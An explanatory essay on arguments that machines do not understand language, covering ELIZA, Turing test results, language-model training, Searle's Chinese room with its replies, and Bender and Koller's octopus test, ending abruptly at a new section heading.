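# The argument that machines do not understand, from Searle's Chinese room to stochastic parrots

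## Programs that use language, and what it means to say they understand

People have held typed conversations with computers since the 1960s, and for nearly as long philosophers, linguists and engineers have disagreed about whether the machine understands any of it. Two arguments against machine understanding dominate the debate. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published the Chinese room argument, in which he argued that following a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* ranks it among the best-known arguments in recent philosophy. In 2020 and 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, writing first with Alexander Koller and then with Timnit Gebru and others, argued that systems built to predict text learn the form of language without its meaning. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors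 called such a system a "stochastic parrot".

Both arguments concern machines whose output already looks right. The oldest well-known example is also simple enough for a reader to follow completely.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the mid-1960s and named it after the heroine of *Pygmalion*, who learns to speak like a lady. Users typed on a typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed back. A separate file of rules, called the script, determined what kind of conversation it could have. The famous script imitated a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school by repeating the patient's remarks as questions.

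*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) includes a sample conversation in which a woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time. The program replies that it is sorry to hear this. When she types, "It's true. I am unhappy", it prints "DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE UNHAPPY".

The rule behind that line is in the script, which Weizenbaum printed as an appendix. The program scans the typed text for keywords, finds none in "It's true", and drops those words at the full stop. In "I am unhappy" the word "I" is a keyword. The program swaps first person for second, which gives YOU ARE UNHAPPY, and then tries the patterns listed under "I" until one fits. The one that fits is:

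`(0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0)`

Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and the inner bracket stands for any one of the four words in it. The bracket is the fifth piece from the left. One of the reply templates attached to this pattern ends in NOT TO BE 5, so the program replaces the 5 with the fifth piece, "unhappy", and prints the result. The pattern has four such templates, which the program uses in turn. It had already used the first, the expression of sympathy, on the boyfriend's remark, which is why the sympathy and the follow-up question come in a natural order.

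Nothing in this procedure depends on what "unhappy" means. Another rule in the script turns "I am" followed by anything into a question about how long the user has been that thing, so "I am a lighthouse" could produce a question about how long the user had been a lighthouse. When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a stock remark such as "PLEASE GO ON" or a reply that it stored earlier. A stored reply produces the most impressive moment in the conversation, when the woman types the single word "Bullies" and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come. The program had kept the boyfriend sentence from near the start because it contained the word "my". Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in a follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, that this reply is the only real continuity in the dialogue. Every other reply responds to the line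 just before it.

ELIZA's users supply the understanding that the program lacks. Weizenbaum had it play a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding because it produces fitting language. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 definition, which says that people read in "far more understanding than is warranted". Nobody disputes that the credit is unwarranted for ELIZA, because its rules are known. But when a program's workings are obscure, calling a user's impression an ELIZA effect assumes that the program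 doesn't understand, which is the point in dispute.

The early evidence for the effect is mostly anecdote. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build the program and knew it was a machine, yet after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of the illusion of understanding, but she may simply not have wanted her employer to read over her shoulder. The Eliza Archaeology project found earlier versions of the sample conversation in MIT's archives, with different wording, and concluded that someone had tidied the text for publication. The program's rules are better documented, because Lane, Hay and colleagues found an original printout of the code among Weizenbaum's papers and got the program running again (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

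### The Turing test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to decide which is which. The machine does well if interrogators are wrong as often as they are when trying to tell a woman from a man pretending to be one.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, meant the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast, not the pass mark for the test.

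Machines now pass versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time, according to UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The researchers also tested ELIZA, which was picked 23% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o, a model from 2024 (21%). Since ELIZA beat a real person in nearly one game in four with a few dozen keyword rules, a single win is very weak evidence that a machine understands.

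Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result with GPT-4. With no time limit, only one participant mistook the model for the human, and Temtsin suspected that short limits explained the successes reported elsewhere. Later work makes it unlikely that short limits are the full explanation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no limit, and their games, played in Finnish, lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Their 36 judges, tested against ChatGPT 5.2, ended with 17 right answers, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, although they typically asked only about five questions each. Temtsin's result may be due more to the age of the model than to the lack of a time limit.

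Many of the Finnish judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. Of the 23 judgments based on it, 2 were right and 15 were wrong, because the model wrote colloquial Finnish well and the judges did not expect it to. The outcome of a Turing test therefore depends partly on what judges believe machines can do. Benjamin Bergen, co-author of the 2025 study, now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", which is different from understanding.

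### How a language model is built

GPT-4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 work differently from ELIZA. Each has at its core a language model, a system that engineers train to predict text. Nobody writes their replies or rules.

The first stage, pretraining, trains the model on an enormous collection of writing. Suppose "The cat sat on the" occurs ten times in it, followed six times by "mat", three times by "floor" and once by "roof". The model gives each possible next word a probability, and at the start of training these probabilities are poor guesses.

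| Next word | Share in the text | Model's probability, early | Model's probability, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| floor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each time, the training procedure compares the guess with the word that really came next and computes a penalty, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. For "mat" the early penalty is −ln 0.2, about 1.61, and the late one is −ln 0.6, about 0.51. Averaged over all ten occurrences, the penalty falls from about 1.40 to 0.90. No other set of probabilities would bring it lower, so driving down the penalty pushes the model towards the actual frequencies. The procedure does this by making small changes to the model's internal numbers, of which there are billions, over and over across the whole collection. To produce text, the system picks a next word according to the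 probabilities, adds it to what is already there, and repeats. (Real models work with pieces of words, which changes nothing here.)

Almost any sentence of some length is new, so a language model cannot rely on counting alone. It has to assign sensible probabilities to what follows strings of words that never occurred in its training text. Much of the later dispute is about what it must learn in order to do this. Bender (2024) says in the lecture slides *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* that a model learns only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next.

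A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions until it has been post-trained. In one post-training method, people compare alternative answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce highly rated kinds of answer. Another method uses tasks where a computer can check the result, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The model produces many attempts, and training makes the steps of the successful ones more likely. Bender's slides include the human ratings as part of the system's design. The ratings fit awkwardly with the phrase "likely to come next", because after post-training the probabilities reflect what raters preferred and which answers were correct, as well as how often people wrote something.

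Most current products can also process images and use tools. Engineers convert images into lists of numbers that the model can process alongside words, and train it on pictures and text together. To use a tool, the model produces text in an agreed format. The surrounding software treats this text as a command, runs a web search or a program, and inserts the result into the text that the model continues from. The model still produces one piece of text after another, but its output now depends on images and tool results as well as a fixed collection of writing.

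### Meaning, and three senses of "understand"

The dispute about such systems relies on a distinction between form and meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on paper, sounds, or bytes in a file. Meaning links a form to something outside language, as the word "unhappy" is linked to how a person feels. Some authors define meaning more narrowly, which affects their conclusions. ELIZA's rules operate only on form.

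Searle draws much the same distinction with the words syntax and semantics. By syntax he means any rules for handling symbols by their shape, which is broader than grammar, and by semantics he means what the symbols are about. Philosophers call being about something intentionality, which has no special connection with intending to do things. A desire for chocolate has intentionality, and so do thoughts about Manhattan and Harry Potter, which are examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Grounding is the connection of words to the things they stand for, through perception, action or other contact with the world. This connection is not always simple, since people talk about Harry Potter without difficulty even though nobody has met him.

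"Understand" is harder, because people use it in at least three senses. In one sense, it names a mental state, perhaps a conscious one, that a listener has when a sentence in her own language makes sense to her and lacks when she hears one in a language she does not know. In his later writings, Searle ties understanding closely to consciousness. Others reject this tie and allow that a program might understand without experiencing anything.

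"Understand" can also mean connecting words to what they are about. Someone who can accurately recite the dictionary entry for "heron" but has no idea that it describes a bird does not understand the word in this sense.

Understanding can also mean being able to use information correctly in new cases. Weizenbaum himself applied this standard in 1966, when he wrote that the crucial test is whether the subject can draw valid conclusions from what it is told. ELIZA failed this test because it discarded nearly everything users typed. If a man said he was not married and later mentioned his wife, the program could not infer that he might be widowed or divorced. A year later Weizenbaum described a new version that could calculate a globe's surface area when given its radius and told that a globe is a sphere. He was willing to say that this program understood what it was told, but he added that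 all understanding is relative to some purpose and that no test of it is absolutely reliable.

That little program shows that one sense of "understand" can apply without the others. It used the sentence about the globe correctly, within narrow limits, though nothing connected its word "globe" to any globe and nobody supposed that it had an experience of grasping the point. Conversely, a student can feel certain of having followed a proof and then be unable to do the next exercise. Performance on new problems is direct evidence about use. It is evidence about the connection between words and things only when combined with a theory of what makes that connection, and it may be hardly any evidence about conscious states.

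Three questions follow. The first is what the Chinese room and the stochastic parrot have in common, given that Searle's target is any computer program and Bender's is learning from text. The second is what the evidence from actual language models shows about meaning and about use. The third is practical. If a machine does not understand what it prints, is that a reason not to rely on it? Weizenbaum raised this question of trust in 1966, when he remarked that people were making more and more decisions based on computer output.

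## Searle's view: no program is enough for understanding

Anyone who read ELIZA's rules could see that the program understood nothing. By the late 1970s, however, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had programs that answered questions about short stories, even when the stories did not state the answers. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, took this work as his main example and argued that a computer running such a program, like an adding machine, understands nothing.

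### Schank's restaurant stories

In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story never mentions it. In another story the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, and people say that he ate it. Schank's programs could give the same answers because they contained a representation of what usually happens in restaurants, which Schank called a script. (ELIZA's script was a different thing, a set of rules for replying.)

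Weizenbaum had called this ability to draw conclusions the crucial test of understanding, so Schank had some reason to use the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained in 1978 that his program SAM understood a story in the sense that it could build a chain of causes representing what took place. Searle argued against two bolder claims, that the machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. He noted that Schank was not committed to either. By 2015 Schank was denying that any computer could understand what you tell it.

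Searle called the view behind the two claims "strong AI". It holds that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands. He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for example because writing a program forces a psychologist to state a hypothesis exactly. The labels don't refer to how capable a system is, so a program could outperform every human expert even if strong AI were false.

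Searle's argument does not depend on the details of Schank's programs. He wrote that it applies equally to ELIZA and to any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. It can carry out any procedure that a digital computer can, so Searle's claim also covers programs that nobody had written in 1980.

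### The room

Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory describes. He therefore imagines doing the computer's job himself. Turing had described a similar "paper machine" in 1948, consisting of a chess program in plain English and a person to carry it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the person would not need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols stood for chess moves.

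In the thought experiment, Searle sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English, which he understands. The rules identify symbols only by their shape, and tell him how to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another and which symbols to hand back. The people outside have names for the batches, the rules and the symbols he hands back, but Searle doesn't know these names.

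| What Searle has in the room | What the people outside call it |
|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese writing | The script |
| Second batch | The story |
| Third batch | The questions |
| Symbols he hands back | The answers |
| Rules in English | The program |

The people outside also send in stories and questions in English, and he answers the questions as he normally would. Searle supposes that the programmers get so good at writing rules, and he gets so good at following them, that his Chinese answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers". Readers outside find his answers equally good in both languages. Yet he understands an English story about a hamburger, while with a Chinese one he knows only which squiggle to write after which.

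Searle grants the programmers complete success at the start, so no later program can refute him by answering better. In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a BBC radio lecture, Searle (1984) insisted that his refutation did not depend on the state of technology. For the same reason, the mistakes of real programs don't support his argument, and the room would satisfy anyone who only wanted correct answers in Chinese. As late as 2001, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the argument because a program that good was science fiction. That objection is much weaker now that interrogators choosing between a language model and a person more often pick the model as the human.

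The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses the argument into three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the first two premises or reword what strong AI claims. The most popular objection, the systems reply, is that the understanding would belong to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answers that he could memorise everything and still understand no Chinese.

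Searle argues more cautiously against the claim that programs explain human understanding. He uses the room to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. He admits he has not shown that programs play no part when a person understands English, and claims only that nobody has given a reason to believe they play one.

Some critics objected that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed: he understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. But his argument depends only on the clear cases at either end. The man in the room lacks any connection between the symbols and what they are about. If understanding were simply producing the right answer in new cases, the room would understand by stipulation, and Searle's argument would fail.

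### From syntax to semantics

The story of the room concerns one man and one language. To get from there to minds in general, Searle in 1984 set out an argument with three premises:

1. Computer programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.

Searle concludes that no program by itself is sufficient for a mind. In the lecture, he treats programs as formal by definition. A program specifies what to do with zeros and ones regardless of what they stand for, so the same program can run on very different machines. He takes it to be obvious that minds have contents, since a person who wishes for a cold beer is thinking about beer.

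Searle used the room to support the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. But he also called that premise a conceptual truth, and said that the parable reminds us of "a fact that we knew all along". If the premise is true only because of what the words "syntax" and "semantics" mean, it needs no thought experiment, and the question becomes whether a running computer has nothing but syntax. If it is a substantial claim about what symbol manipulation can produce, the room has to establish it, and a single case may not be enough.

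David Chalmers parodied the argument to raise the question about running computers. His parody says that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The conclusion is absurd because baking is a physical process that the recipe only specifies, and a running program is a physical process too.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, answers a point of this kind. He accepts that real computers have physical effects, and says his own gave off heat and a humming noise. But he argues that a supporter of strong AI cannot appeal to these effects, because on that view the hardware does not matter and the program could just as well run on old beer cans powered by windmills. This answer works against someone who thinks silicon has special powers, but less well against Chalmers, who holds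 that some properties depend only on how a system's causes and effects are organised. Beer cans and silicon chips that run the same program share that organisation.

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines. He allowed that a thinking machine might be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, but argued that it would need causal powers at least equal to the brain's and could not get them just by running a program. He compared the mind with photosynthesis and lactation, since nobody expects a computer simulation of either to produce sugar or milk. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland asked which of the brain's causal powers he meant, since these include the power to smell bad when rotting. They said he presumably meant the relevant ones, and that experiments were needed to find out which those are.

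### The luminous room

In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) objected mainly that Searle had assumed what he needed to prove. His premise, "syntax is not sufficient for semantics", is almost the same statement as his conclusion, "programs are not sufficient for minds", and they reckoned that the premise carries 90% of the weight of the conclusion. Classical AI research rested on the hypothesis that the right manipulation of symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states that people have, and Searle could not refute that hypothesis by asserting that it was false.

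Paul and Patricia Churchland built a parallel argument about light to show that the Chinese room does not settle the matter. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagined a critic who replies that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone are not sufficient for luminance. As proof, the critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the man is producing electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

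Maxwell was still right. The magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light, but it moves about 10¹⁵ times too slowly for human eyes to see them. The magnet experiment is no evidence about the nature of light, and the Churchlands say the same of the Chinese room and the nature of meaning. They agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they allow that his premise may be true, but they argue that he cannot know that it is from how the room looks.

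Searle replied that the two cases differ because physicists can explain light by the causal powers of electromagnetic waves, whereas zeros and ones have no physical powers for research to discover. A symbol, as a symbol, can only bring about the next step of the program. He also tried to show that the opposite view leads to absurdity. Suppose the man in the room gets bored and treats the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while a woman at the window reads them as stock market predictions. According to Searle, nothing in the room could determine whether it was thinking about China, chess or shares, because the symbols have no meaning of their own.

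The chess example is better evidence for Searle's premise than the room itself, because it gives a reason why the shapes of symbols alone might not determine their meaning. But Searle asserts that other readings are possible without showing that a long conversation about someone's favourite colour could be read throughout as sensible chess. The example also concerns symbols cut off from the world, so it leaves open whether causes outside the room could determine what the symbols mean, as supporters of the robot reply believe.

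### Simulating a brain

Searle had met one objection, the brain simulator reply, in Berkeley and at MIT. It concerns a program that contains no restaurant scripts and instead reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. If we deny that the machine understands the story, the objection goes, we must also deny that the Chinese speaker does. Searle thought this an odd objection for believers in strong AI to make, because their whole idea was that we can know how the mind works without knowing how the brain works.

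Searle answers by replacing the baskets of symbols with water pipes. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between nerve cells, in the Chinese speaker's brain. The man uses his English instructions to find which valves to open, and when he has turned the right ones in order, the Chinese answers come out at the far end. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle thinks the pipes obviously don't either. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of nerve-cell firings but not their power to produce mental states.

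The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pipe example changes the basis of the argument. In the original room, Searle could report from his own point of view that he did not understand. Nobody can report what it is like to be the pipes, so the example relies on the feeling that plumbing can't understand anything. The gradual version is harder for Searle. In it, a man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons, and surgeons replace them one at a time with artificial ones that Searle operates by radio from his room. Each replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, so Otto goes on talking as before. It is hard to say which replacement makes Otto stop understanding what he says, but that does not prove that nothing changes, since it is equally hard to say which lost hair makes a man bald.

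Searle maintained his answer in *John Searle*, an interview by Almond (2009). Almond asked him about a brain simulation accurate down to the atoms. Searle replied that an equally detailed simulation of digestion would not digest a pizza, and that simulating a rainstorm gives nobody a reason to bring an umbrella.

Whether the comparison is fair depends on what kind of thing understanding is. An artificial heart really pumps blood, and a person with an artificial leg really walks, because pumping and walking are activities that different materials can perform. Wetness, however, depends on the material. Searle thinks understanding is like wetness and digestion, while his opponents think it is like pumping, and examples about rain cannot settle which view is right.

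### The Chinese gym

In 1980 most AI programs consisted of rules written by people. Ten years later researchers were also building neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Training adjusts the strengths until the network gives the right output for a set of examples. Churchland and Churchland argued that the Chinese room argument, even if it is sound, does not apply to such networks, because they do not work by applying rules to symbols. Today's language models are neural networks, so if the Churchlands were right, the argument does not apply to them either.

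Searle had two answers. One was that a machine that works step by step can compute anything a parallel network can, and that most networks of the time were programs running on ordinary computers. If the man in the room is computationally equivalent to the network and does not understand Chinese just by computing, then neither does the network.

This equivalence is limited, because two systems can give the same outputs for the same inputs and work very differently inside. The Churchlands thought that difference mattered. Searle's other answer addresses it by keeping the network's structure. He imagines a gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one part of the network. The gym answers Chinese questions correctly, but none of the men understands any Chinese, and Searle says that the system as a whole has no way to learn what any word means. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich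 had published a similar story in 1961, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

The Churchlands found the gym less convincing than the room. They said it is irrelevant that no man in the gym understands Chinese, because no neuron in a brain understands English either. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over 10³ connections each, so they calculated that a faithful copy, with a person for every neuron and a child to run along every connection, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought the default assumption should be that such a gym, if built, would think. Searle conceded that a large enough gym might develop mental features of its own, but said that computation would not be the reason.

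Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, argues that extending the argument to networks is fallacious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the objection, Searle himself insists that a simulation need not share the properties of the thing it simulates, so he cannot conclude that a network does not understand because a man simulating it does not. The objection is sound, and it protects the claim that some physical network, such as a brain, understands for reasons that the simulation leaves out. But it does not protect the claim that a network understands solely because of what it computes, since the men in the gym compute the same thing.

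Searle's argument is about as strong or as weak against language models as it was against Schank's programs. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, and a computer runs it by multiplying and adding them. A person with enough paper and time could do the same. The person could also train the model, because working out the penalty for each guess and adjusting the numbers are arithmetic too. It makes no difference that nobody wrote the model's rules by hand, because Searle's premise covers any formal procedure, wherever it came from. Anyone who thinks a language model understands must either give a reply that would also have worked against the original Chinese room argument or point to something besides the computation.

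### How far to trust the intuition

Several of the replies so far end with a strange system and a strong feeling that it understands nothing. Ned Block wrote in 1980 that the argument depends on intuitions about which things think, and that such intuitions can be wrong. Daniel Dennett called the room an "intuition pump". Steven Pinker thinks Searle has only explored how English speakers use the word "understand", and he cites a science fiction story in which aliens cannot believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

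The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects more specific reasons for suspicion. Larry Hauser objects to the step from "it seems to me that I understand nothing" to "I understand nothing", since the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it. Others object that the man is too slow. A person working through the rules by hand would take an enormous time over each answer, and Dennett argues that thinking that slow isn't intelligence. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and his position is stronger. Meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would give us no reason to conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

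Searle denied that his argument had anything to do with common sense and said that it rested on a logical truth about syntax and semantics. He has a fair case for the original room, where the man cannot say what any of the symbols stands for and nothing in his instructions would tell him, so his ignorance is more than a feeling. The critics' suspicion that Searle relies on common sense has more support in the cases of the pipes and the gym, because nobody there is in a position to report whether the whole system understands.

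### Other minds, consciousness and what nobody could detect

According to the other minds reply, we know that other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, consistency requires us to say that it understands too. Searle answered that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that since the program can run without any understanding, what we attribute to people must be more than running a program.

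Searle said we credit dogs and monkeys with mental states because we cannot otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because their bodies are made of much the same stuff as ours. He admitted that a robot that behaved just like a person would persuade us too, until we learned that a formal program was producing the behaviour. We would then regard it as an "ingenious mechanical dummy". But learning about the program will change a person's mind only if they already accept that programs are not enough for understanding. Otherwise, they have learned how the robot understands, and have no reason to think that it doesn't.

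By 2010 Searle was describing the conclusion differently, saying the room had shown that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or intentionality. He reasoned that different physical systems can run the same program, so describing a system only by its program leaves out the specific biological powers by which brains cause mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the 1980 argument does not directly support the new wording. The man in the room is conscious the whole time but doesn't know what the symbols mean. Dennett thinks Searle conflated the claim that syntax cannot produce meaning with the claim that it cannot produce consciousness of meaning.

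Searle applied his view to newer AI in October 2014, when he reviewed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which warns of machines far more capable than people. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes his judgement that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle wrote that there was therefore no real danger of their rising up and killing us all by themselves. The Chinese room argument alone does not support that conclusion, since a chess program can beat a person without wanting to win. Kuhn (2025), in *John Searle (1932-2025)*, records that Searle died on 17 September 2025.

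If a system can use language perfectly without understanding it, no conversation can reveal whether it understands. Asking it directly doesn't help, because training on human writing and human ratings could produce a yes or a no whether or not it understood. In 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words and then, when asked about Searle, agreed that his argument applied to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that "real" understanding, on this account, may be undetectable, without effects and irrelevant to everything we use language for. It adds that natural selection works on what animals do, so if an animal without understanding could do all the same things, selection could never have favoured understanding.

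In his replies to Almond, Searle accepted that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human being with no mental life at all. He also said that animals need consciousness and intentionality to feed, fight, flee and reproduce. These claims are compatible if consciousness is how animals happen to do these things, just as birds fly by flapping although aeroplanes don't. Consciousness would then have effects in animals, and evolution could have favoured it over the available alternatives. A conversation with a machine would still give no evidence of whether the machine was conscious.

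## The view of Bender and colleagues: text prediction gives form without meaning

Searle's argument covers every computer program, whatever it does and however anyone made it. In 2020 two linguists, Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University, made a narrower argument about one way of making a program. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

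Bender and Koller were reacting to the reception of BERT, a Google language model that had set record scores on many language tests. Some researchers wrote that such models understood or comprehended language. Bender and Koller called these claims "gross overclaims" if they meant human-like understanding, and pointed to two studies from 2019 in which high scores had come from shortcuts. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT did surprisingly well. BERT's score fell to chance when they added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that giveaway words no longer pointed to the right answer. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied heavily on how much wording the two sentences shared, and it did significantly worse than chance on pairs where this clue was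 misleading.

These experiments showed one model relying on shortcuts in two tests, and a later model might do better. Bender and Koller therefore offered a theoretical argument meant to apply to any system of this kind, however large.

### Meaning as a relation

People talk in order to get something across. They may want to inform someone, ask for something or just be sociable, and Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent. If E is the set of all expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, they define meaning as a relation between the two:

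M ⊆ E × I

Bender and colleagues define meaning as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. They define understanding an expression as recovering i from e.

Most expressions belong to many such pairs. "It's cold in here" can be a complaint or a request to shut the window. Bender and Koller therefore add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with the conventional meaning it keeps across uses. For "It's cold in here", this is roughly that the temperature around the speaker is low. They leave open exactly what conventional meanings are, but they require some way to compare them with something outside language, for example to check whether a sentence is true.

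In a conversation, the speaker chooses an expression whose conventional meaning suits her intent. The listener uses C to get from the words to their conventional meaning, then uses what he knows about the situation and the speaker to work out the intent. The second step can be long. In an example borrowed from the psychologist Herbert Clark, someone says that a photographer asked him "to do a Napoleon", and the listener has to realise that this means posing with a hand inside the coat.

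On this definition, understanding a sentence is different from knowing whether it is true, since a person who understands a lie has grasped what the liar wanted to convey. Intents can be about physical objects, but also about bank accounts, computer files or a world the speaker has imagined.

A collection of text contains expressions, but no intents or conventional meanings. Bender and Koller conclude that it does not carry enough information for a system to learn either M or C. That conclusion does not follow from the definitions alone, because people often use traces to learn about things they cannot observe. Bender and Koller describe text as a projection of people's intents into linguistic form. An X-ray image is also a projection, and a doctor can find a broken bone in it. But the doctor already knows what bones are, and a system that has only had text starts with no such knowledge.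 Bender and Koller consider it "hopeless" to reconstruct intents from form alone, and they argue for this with thought experiments.

### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate uninhabited islands. Each finds a telegraph, and they begin sending each other messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent deep-sea octopus, taps into the cable. He cannot visit or see the islands and at first knows no English, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time he learns to predict how B will reply to A, and notices that certain words occur in similar contexts. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B. The question is whether A will notice.

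O is intelligent by stipulation, so if he fails to learn meaning, the reason must be the material he learned from. If even he cannot learn meaning from form, a language model can't either. O is not a direct stand-in for an AI system, and in *Media*, an annotated list of her press coverage, Bender complains that a Vox podcast misrepresented the octopus as one.

At first, the conversation stays on A and B's usual topic, daily life on their islands, and O may well go undetected. Small talk is mainly social, and his replies only have to fit with what came before.

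Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how it went and what could be improved. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he could not build the catapult even if he had the materials. But he may recognise that A's message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" He sends that, and A may be satisfied. According to Bender and Koller, this is only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning.

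Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon out of them. O has no idea what she is talking about. To give a useful answer, he would have to connect her words with real objects, reason, and invent something. Bender and Koller write that the bear eats A before she notices the deception, but that O would otherwise have failed the Turing test at this point.

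Bender and colleagues use the argument to predict that any system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect what it says to the world. Searle made no such prediction, since he assumed that the Chinese room gives perfect answers.

Bender and Koller also tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They had it continue a story in which a man with some sticks asks a survivalist for help, and printed the first five results. In one, the survivalist tells the man to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, he tells the man to put the sticks over his head, and says the man's heart will then stop and he will feel no fear. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that this addition problem was beyond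 "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text prediction. Five attempts by one early model are very little evidence for such a broad claim, and later models do much harder sums, though most of them have also had other kinds of training.

The story has a weakness as an argument about meaning, because O's failure could have either of two causes. He has only ever listened to two islanders chatting. If they never mentioned bears or weapons, he lacks information about both, as well as knowledge of what the words refer to. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text from the internet, which includes plenty of advice about bears.

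Bender and Koller answer a similar objection by saying that the amount of text makes no difference, since O can listen for as long as he likes. They argue that people constantly have new things to say, so he would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. But O can also generalise, because the story lets him notice that "coconut" behaves like "mango" and answer a message he has never seen before. The story can't show how far a learner could get by generalising like this, which has to be tested by experiment.

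### Java and photographs

Solving the bear problem requires reasoning and invention as well as knowing what words mean. Bender and Koller therefore added two narrower tests of learning the meaning relation alone.

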